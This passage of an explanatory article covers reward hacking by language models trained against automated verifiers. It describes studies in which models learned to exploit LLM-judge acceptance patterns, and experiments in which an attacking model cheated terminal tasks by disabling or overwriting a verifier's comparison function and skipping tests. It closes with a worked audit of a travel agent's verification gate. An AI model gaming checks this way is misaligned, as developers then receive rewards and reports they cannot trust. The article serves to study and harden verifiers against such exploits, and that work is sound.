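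The judge was more likely to accept "Thought process:" than "{", but the model exploited "{" first, at step 40. Use of "Thought process:" rose sharply ten steps later, and it had replaced "{" by the end of training. Exposure predicts only which pattern the model exploits first. Once most attempts use one pattern, another that the judge accepts more often can overtake it.

In the main experiment, 12 of 36 training runs led to exploitation. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for acceptance rate alone. Acceptance rate is therefore a good guide to which patterns are dangerous, and exposure mainly helps identify which one will be exploited first.

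Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the other six, they chose two patterns for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and exposure's prediction was correct every time.

All but three of these runs started from models that had been taught the patterns, and the three exceptions showed no exploitation. Without such teaching, only 19 of 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns, too few for training to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the fine-tuning examples, where they made up about a quarter of the data in the other main runs and 3–4% in the six two-pattern runs. The results show which pattern becomes dominant when a model already produces several, but not how often a model would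 find one by itself. The only model trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When few honest attempts in a group succeed, an accepted exploit receives a larger advantage, in this case about 2.6 times what it would have received on easy problems. A developer of the travel agent should therefore sample itineraries for difficult requests, sort the wrongly accepted ones by type of fault, and repair the most common type first. If a pattern never appears in about 4,000 samples, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs in no more than 0.075% of attempts.

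Fixing only the most exposed flaw might not help much. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the previously dominant exploit pattern, another replaced it, and the first exploit came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Automatic repair

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use language models to repeatedly find and fix flaws in verifiers. They work mainly with command-line tasks, where an agent can cheat by changing the program that runs the tests.

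They first separate the verifier's workspace from the agent's. The verifier runs in a fresh environment, and only the files that the agent was supposed to produce are copied into it. Zeng and colleagues then repeat three steps, up to 15 times:

1. One model reads the verifier's code and tries to get full reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, another model changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of copied files to block the exploit.
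3. The change has to pass three checks. A model reviews whether the task still means the same thing, known valid solutions have to pass, and another model has to solve the task from scratch without seeing the verifier.

If a change fails any of these checks, the second model gets the reasons and tries again.

The relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna repaired the verifiers for 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. Zeng and colleagues then told the stronger Claude Opus 5 either to solve the tasks honestly or to cheat. The table shows Opus's success rate per attempt. In the last two columns, Opus also had a list of known exploits or the verifier's code.

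| Verifier | Honest attempts | Cheating | Cheating, with known exploits | Cheating, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Repaired without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separation alone stopped most known exploits but barely affected an attacking model that could read the code. Repeated repairs helped more, because blocking one exploit often exposed another. In one task, the attacking model disabled a comparison function the verifier used. The model repairing the verifier replaced the function, but the attacker overwrote the replacement and, in later attacks, skipped the tests altogether.

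The last row of the table shows the risk of rejecting valid work. Without the three checks, the repaired verifiers were harder to cheat, but the success rate for honest attempts fell by about 20 percentage points. In one task, which was to write an image classifier, a repair reduced the set of copied files, and all 11 known solutions still passed. But the model solving the task from scratch had organised its program differently, and the verifier failed it because one of its files was missing. The corrected repair included that file.

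The checks didn't remove this risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on honest attempts fell from 92.5% to 84.5% on 155 tasks from another collection, SETA. Some of the lost successes may have been accidental shortcuts that the original verifiers accepted, since Zeng and colleagues counted any rewarded attempt as an honest success.

The repairs cost an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task. Many flaws remained. When Opus had the code, it could still cheat on 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Zeng and colleagues didn't train an agent with the repaired verifiers, so the effect on learning is unknown.

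For the travel agent, separation would mean taking tool responses from the system's log, which the agent can't edit. The agent could still write an itinerary that confuses the judge.

### A worked audit of a two-stage gate

These methods can be combined to test a gate like the travel agent's, which first checks feasibility and then compares the itinerary with each tool response. The audit below is an invented example.

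The developer starts by writing pairs of itineraries that differ in one respect. Each pair tests one of the two checks.

| Check | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The train arrives at 1:30 p.m. | The train arrives at 3:40 p.m. |
| Feasibility | The hotel is booked from June 26 | The hotel is booked from June 27 |
| Turn | The G3124 leaves at 06:54, as in the train list | The G3124 leaves at 07:30 |
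| Turn | The itinerary leaves out an unsuitable flight | The itinerary includes a flight that no search returned |

A person or a program should confirm that each bad version is wrong and each good version is acceptable. The good versions should include unusual ones, such as the itinerary with a discarded flight search, because a strict judge may reject them.

The next step is to measure the selection error. For a verifier that only passes or fails work, this is

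$$\frac{1 - (\text{share of good work accepted}) + (\text{share of bad work accepted})}{2}$$

or $(1 - J)/2$, where $J$ is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Suppose the feasibility check passes 95% of feasible plans and 10% of infeasible ones. Its selection error is (1 − 0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. If a turn check passes 97% of consistent turns and 20% of inconsistent ones, its selection error on a single turn is 0.115.

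The developer should also test the whole gate, because its errors can't be inferred from those of its parts. The table assumes seven turns per run, independent errors, and equal numbers of feasibility pairs and turn pairs.

| Verifier | Feasibility pairs | Turn pairs | All pairs | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility check alone | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.29 | +0.24 |
| Seven turn checks alone | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | +0.15 |
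| Both | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

Each check alone performs at chance on the pairs designed to test the other. The gate does better overall, but it does worse than the feasibility check on feasibility pairs because the turn checks reject some good itineraries. On average, the gate scores work too low, while each check alone scores it too high. If Arunkumar and colleagues' results carry over, the gate is more likely to slow learning than to encourage padding. An average can still hide a single type of fault that the gate always accepts, such as an invented itinerary with no tool calls.

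The audit can also help the developer decide what to fix first. Halving the turn check's false accepts, from 20% to 10%, would lower the gate's selection error from 0.18 to 0.16. Passing 99% of consistent turns instead of 97% would lower it to 0.13, because that improvement applies to all seven turns. But if sampled itineraries show that the agent already produces one of the falsely accepted faults, the developer should first make the check catch that fault, because training could make it more common.

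Once training starts, the verifier's own verdicts can't reveal its false accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that accepts all correct work. Such a verifier gives the same rewards whether everything it accepts is correct or some of it is wrong. Training therefore produces the same records in both cases, and no monitor that uses only those records can tell them apart. Someone has to check a sample of the accepted work by other means.

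One way to do this is with a held-out judge, which scores samples from training but never supplies the reward. The reference panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used had this role. For the travel agent, the results might look like this:

| Training step | Accepted by the gate | Accepted itineraries that the held-out judge approves | Itineraries that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 81% | 31% |
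| 100 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 200 | 75% | 55% | 41% |

The gate's acceptance rate rises throughout, but the share of itineraries that pass both verifiers falls after step 100. The developer should go back to the version from step 100 and read the itineraries on which the two verifiers disagree. Each new fault can become another test pair. After repairing the gate, the developer should rerun all the old pairs and have another model plan some trips from scratch to check that good itineraries still pass.

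Checks like this have to continue throughout training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that penalises known shortcuts. Its developers update the list of shortcuts after each training interval, because a more capable agent may find ones that the original agent never used.

The held-out judge will also make mistakes, and it may share some of them with the gate if both are language models. It should therefore be a different model from DeepSeek-R1, which performs both of the gate's checks. A program can look up train times in the stored tool responses, and people should review some of the held-out judge's verdicts. They should also read a sample of rejected itineraries, because the gate may have rejected some good plans.
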